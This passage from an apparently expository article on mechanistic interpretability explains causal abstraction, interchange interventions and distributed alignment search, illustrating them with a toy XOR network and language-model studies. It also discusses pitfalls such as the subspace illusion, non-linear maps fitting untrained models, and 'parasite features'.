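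The results fit this account fairly well. The sum of the neurons' individual effects, scaled down somewhat, explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Separate subsets also worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial preference was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz cautions that the cutoff was chosen after seeing some of the data.

In the two-pathway network, changing one pathway has no effect when X is 1, because the other is enough. In these language models, by contrast, changing any one of several small groups alters the answer. The experiment therefore shows that different interventions can have the same effect, not that the model has several complete mechanisms for finding the answer.

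Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the model's preference between two tokens and did not check them by having the model write out its answer. Patching in activations from a different two-step question also weakened the preference for the right answer considerably, so part of the effect comes from disruption rather than from information about Simba. Yavuz also did not test Goodfire's own 18 neurons.

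### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Much of mechanistic interpretability is realist, in that it assumes a network implements a particular algorithm and an explanation is right only if it describes that algorithm. A realist would say that {A} is a wrong account of a network that also uses B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, without rejecting this view, that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so the question must be identifiable. Criteria such as simplicity can narrow the choice, but they don't favor either {A} or {B} over the other.

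A pragmatist judges an explanation by what people can do with it, so several may be acceptable. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also describe a dispute in interpretability. Makelov and colleagues criticized interventions that can work through normally dormant pathways, because the resulting explanations may misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that such an explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model.

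Whether that reply is good enough depends on what the explanation is for. {A} predicts Y from X in the two-pathway network as well as {A, B} does, and it is simpler. But it is a poor guide to stopping the network from ever outputting 1, because disabling A alone changes nothing. A pragmatist therefore also has to say which questions an explanation should answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatists about the choice of questions, but holds that once researchers have fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, there is an objective answer to which explanation is best. It also warns that a practical benchmark can make a useless explanation look good if nobody compares that explanation with one from a randomized network.

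Realists also face a difficulty. If an explanation has to predict the result of every possible intervention, the safest choice is the full network, which is too complicated for anyone to follow. A readable explanation has to leave out some of those predictions, and other explanations may then predict the rest equally well.

We can keep an explanation both short and unique by describing the network more coarsely. If we treat A and B as a single variable that stands for X and always change them together, we no longer have to choose between {A} and {B}. However, this description can't predict what happens when only one of them changes.

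## When activations show that a network follows an algorithm

The claim that a language model adds two numbers by adding the digits and carrying a one is a very coarse description of the model, but it can be tested. If it is true, something inside the model must represent the carried one, and changing that representation should change the answer in the way the algorithm implies. *Causal abstraction* formalizes this test.

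### Matching an algorithm to a network

The test needs an algorithm whose steps are variables, each computed from earlier ones. It also needs a map that assigns a group of activations to each variable and translates the group's values into the variable's values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention,

translation of (network's state after the intervention) = algorithm's state after (translation of the intervention)

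*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a definition in which the groups of activations can't overlap, and a leftover group may hold activations that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The definition doesn't require the algorithm to be simple. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

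Researchers usually test only values that occur on real inputs. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on a *base* input but overwrite one group of activations with its values from a *source* input. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. This is activation patching with a prediction attached. The score is

interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) = swaps where the two outputs match / all swaps tested

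### Every swap in the XOR network

One algorithm computes "x1 OR x2" and "x1 AND x2", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. We map h1 to OR and h2 to AND, counting any positive activation as true, and put s and h3 in the leftover group. The network's answer is 1 when y exceeds 0.5.

We can swap h1 or h2 in each of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs, which makes 32 swaps. With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying h2 gives y = 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer is 0. The algorithm also outputs 0, because AND becomes true. Copying h1 instead gives y = 2, so the answer is 1. The algorithm also outputs 1, because OR was already true. All 32 swaps match, so the IIA is 1.

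The result changes if we use the exact value of y, as it did for the logical and arithmetical descriptions in the first section. Copying h1 from (1, 1) into (1, 0) makes y equal 2, but "OR and not AND" can only output 0 or 1. An algorithm that counts the inputs equal to 1 and subtracts 2 × AND would also output 2, because the copy changes the count from 1 to 2.

| Algorithm | Matches with y cut off at 0.5 | Matches with y read exactly |
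|---|---|---|
| OR and not AND | 32 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Count minus twice AND | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Store x1 in h3, then compare it with x2 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Whether the logical algorithm passes therefore depends on how we measure the output. Experiments on language models often check only which answer scores highest, a coarse measure like the cutoff at 0.5.

The last row tests whether h3 stores a copy of x1. Swapping h3 never changes the output, so the output matches the algorithm's prediction only when the base and source have the same x1, which happens half the time. An unused unit therefore scores an IIA of 0.5 here, and researchers should compare any IIA with the score they would get without swapping anything.

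### Searching for a variable among rotated activations

A trained network may not store a variable in any single neuron. Suppose a version of the XOR network stored the rotated values from an earlier section, u = 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2 and v = −0.8·h1 + 0.6·h2, and computed the output as y = −u − 2v. Copying u from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) gives −2 + 1.6 = −0.4. The output would be 2 if u were the count and −1 if u were AND, so u is neither. But the combination 0.6·u − 0.8·v equals h1, and copying that combination gives 2, as expected for the count.

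*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for such combinations automatically. A researcher picks a layer, an algorithm and a number of coordinates, k, to swap. The program rotates the activations a of both runs with a matrix R, swaps k coordinates and rotates back:

new activations = R⁻¹ × (k coordinates of R·a from the source, the rest of R·a from the base)

It then runs the rest of the network and uses gradients to adjust R until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. With k = 1, the swap takes place along a single direction w of length 1, and the formula becomes

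new activations = a(base) + (w·a(source) − w·a(base)) × w

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search for k, the number of directions to swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a version that learns only those k directions, not a full rotation. The paper concludes that a Llama model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

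One early success involved a task from animal psychology in which a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two decisions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that researchers could not find sets of neurons in a trained network that corresponded to these decisions, but that rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal the decisions.

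But a learned rotation may not be the only one that works. In the rotated XOR network, we can also leave u and v as they are and treat u as AND (true only when u is 2) and v as OR (true when v is negative). With the cutoff at 0.5, all 32 swaps match again. So the same algorithm fits two different sets of directions perfectly, and a search could return either.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised the more serious concern that a search may find a direction that controls the output even though the network never uses it. Such a direction can combine two unrelated parts. One part differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but is *dormant*, meaning it has the same value on both inputs.

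The XOR network already contains the first part, h3. For the second, add a unit g that is 0 on every input and has an output weight of 2:

y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3 + 2·g

Swapping h3 alone does nothing because its output weight is 0, and swapping g alone does nothing because g is 0 on both inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 0). Swapping along the direction that points equally towards h3 and g does change y. The activations for the two inputs differ by 1/√2 along this direction, entirely because of h3, but the patch adds 0.5 to both h3 and g. On the base input (0, 0), g becomes 0.5 and y rises from 0 to 1, as if x1 had changed from 0 to 1. The reverse swap lowers y from 1 to 0.

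If x2 is 0 in all the test inputs, the result of every swap is consistent with the claim that this direction stores x1 for a later comparison with x2. The claim fails when x2 is 1. Copying the value along this direction from (1, 1) into (0, 1) raises y to 2, but y should become 0 if the claim is true.

MLP layers contain many directions that could form such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 perpendicular directions in the space of neuron activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the John and Mary task and found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, even though earlier circuit analysis had found that the layer contributes very little. They argue that similar directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that exchange a feature.

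They also found that patching a fact along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights, like those ROME makes. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor predictor of where editing succeeds.

Makelov and colleagues still used DAS to find another direction for the names' positions. They looked where the known circuit suggested one would be, and further experiments supported the direction's role. They consider patching in the residual stream less prone to the illusion than patching inside an MLP.

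Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it also covers intuitive, desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They also argue that a real representation can overlap with directions that have no effect on later units. Suppose two units both equal x1 but only the second affects later units. The activations vary along a direction that points equally towards both units, and swapping activations along it transfers x1 correctly, even though the change to the first unit has no effect on later units.

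The objection seems right that an ignored part doesn't make a direction misleading. The direction in the example with g is misleading because the part that affects the output never varies on ordinary inputs. A researcher with a complete record can check this directly for the inputs in the record.

### Any network, any algorithm

DAS permits only rotations, but causal abstraction itself doesn't limit the map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, under five conditions:

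- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output results from at least one setting of the activations.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs. Roughly, it holds because the activations identify the base and source inputs, and some setting of the activations produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore match each combination of inputs to activations that produce the required answer. Sutter and colleagues consider the theorem's conditions reasonable for real networks but note that the second and third can fail in some cases.

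The XOR network shows how a map can do the work. Take the algorithm that stores x1 and compares it with x2, which scored 8 out of 16 with h3 as the stored copy. Before swapping, translate the hidden units into

- p = h3
- q = h1 − h3
- r = h2 − ReLU(h1 − 1)

On all four inputs, p equals x1, q equals x2 and r is 0. The map is reversible, since h3 = p, h1 = p + q and h2 = r + ReLU(p + q − 1). If we swap p from (1, 0) into (0, 1), then p and q are both 1. Translating back gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0, as the algorithm predicts. All 16 swaps now match, but the ReLU in the map computed the new value of h2, not the network.

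No single direction in this hidden layer could pass the same test. The algorithm requires y to fall both when we copy x1 from (1, 0) into (0, 1) and when we copy it from (0, 1) into (1, 0). Along any one direction, these changes to y are equal and opposite, so they can't both lower it. Restricting the map to a single direction therefore makes it possible for the algorithm to fail the test.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

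Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps on real networks, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Their nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in a small network's third layer than in its earlier ones, which would suggest that the two decisions were no longer easy to find there. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complicated map also scored above 80% on a network with random weights.

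They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the John and Mary task. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB, as in "A and B ... A gave to B", or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps made the algorithm fit models of every size, and the fit was perfect when the models had random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

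The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, even at the very start. A rotation's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached perfect only in the fully trained model. If we treat the untrained model as a randomized-network control, the rotation's score is some evidence that training produced the algorithm, but the eight-layer map's score is not.

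The result for rotations doesn't settle which maps researchers should allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find it intuitive that the result favors linear representations, but say they can't justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Researchers had a similar dispute over how complex a probe may be, and they never agreed on a limit. They can report the IIA for several maps of increasing complexity, since a single score from a powerful map is little evidence of what the network computes.

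### What a linear map takes for granted

Using individual neurons as variables assumes that each variable has its own neurons, while using a rotation assumes that each has its own direction or set of directions, which may span multiple neurons. The second assumption is the *linear representation hypothesis*. If it is false for a particular variable, DAS may fail to find that variable even though the network stores it in another form.

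Geiger and colleagues describe an example in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. In networks trained to repeat a sequence, a direction encodes the symbol, and the size of the activation along it encodes the position. Suppose "a" adds 1 along its direction in the first position and 0.1 in the second, so the sequence "aa" gives 1.1. Changing only the first "a" requires a map that separates the 1 from the 0.1, which no rotation can do because both lie on the same line.

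Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model has been shown to store nonlinearly, although some features need more than one dimension. Many successful experiments with linear maps also support the hypothesis that models store variables linearly, but researchers who use only linear maps will find only the variables that such maps can recover.

### False matches with linear maps

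Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" is followed by "is", and "The woman next to the counter" by "are". All the subjects were singular, so a model that knows English should prefer "is" in both cases.

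They trained a map to make the language model Pythia-1B follow this rule when they swapped activations between sentences. The map rotated the activations, then applied a reversible linear map to two of the coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Swaps made with this map strongly affected the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, including on test prompts not used in training. Pure rotations had some effect but worked less consistently.

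The map had connected a direction that distinguishes men from women to one that controls the verb's number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that a linear map can always make such a connection if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction, and similar enough within each group, compared with how far the map must move the activations along the second. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can do it too.

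Unlike the unit g, the two directions can both be active and useful. The model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and the second direction may affect verbs in ordinary sentences. Checking whether each part of the direction varies on real inputs would therefore not expose the problem. The argument that the match is false depends on the two directions being causally unrelated, which the researchers admit is hard to define in a neural network. For gender and verb number, this is easy to judge from knowledge of English.

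It is harder to tell whether a model follows an algorithm when it might plausibly do so. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of two-digit additions, and one proposed algorithm has a variable for the carried one. For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the algorithm carries a one and gets 91. If we replace the variable with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the algorithm gives 81. In an earlier benchmark, rotations failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map of Sutter, Yao and colleagues produced the predicted changes.

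They then removed the two dimensions that their map used and let the model add as usual. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Of the 100 possible combinations of ones digits, 45 require a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model stored that information only in those two dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage. They also don't conclude that the model has no variable for the carried one, since it could store such a variable nonlinearly.

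Another check was to move the activations to many points in the plane of those two dimensions and record how the output changed. For the carried one, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The agreement result is what would be expected of a feature that the model uses, because the feature's natural values should have the same effects as values that researchers write in.

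### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps, which resembles Putnam and Searle's long-debated argument that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They draw a different lesson from the theorem, though, and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whatever kind of map connects the two, because even a very complicated map tells researchers which interventions would produce the algorithm's outputs. But such a map may lack explanatory value, because people usually want to know what a network will do in cases they haven't examined.

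For example, suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two pairs have the same relation (both match or both differ). If the child makes the third judgment by comparing the first two, the skill should carry over to arrows pointing up and down, provided the child can tell those apart. If it doesn't, the algorithm describes only how the child handles the original shapes and faces.

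Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran a comparable test on the John and Mary task. When none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in the training sentences, the IIA of their nonlinear map was low. A map that had found the model's own variable for the order of the names should have worked on new names too. Geiger and colleagues cite more encouraging work by Huang and others, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. In one such version, the task was still to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, but the currency changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

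A false result can pass tests on new inputs if they are too similar to the original ones. The map that linked gender to verb number also worked on new prompts, because they had the same structure as the training prompts and the two directions it relied on were still present. Likewise, the false direction through g passes on every input where x2 is 0, so detecting it requires inputs where x2 is 1.
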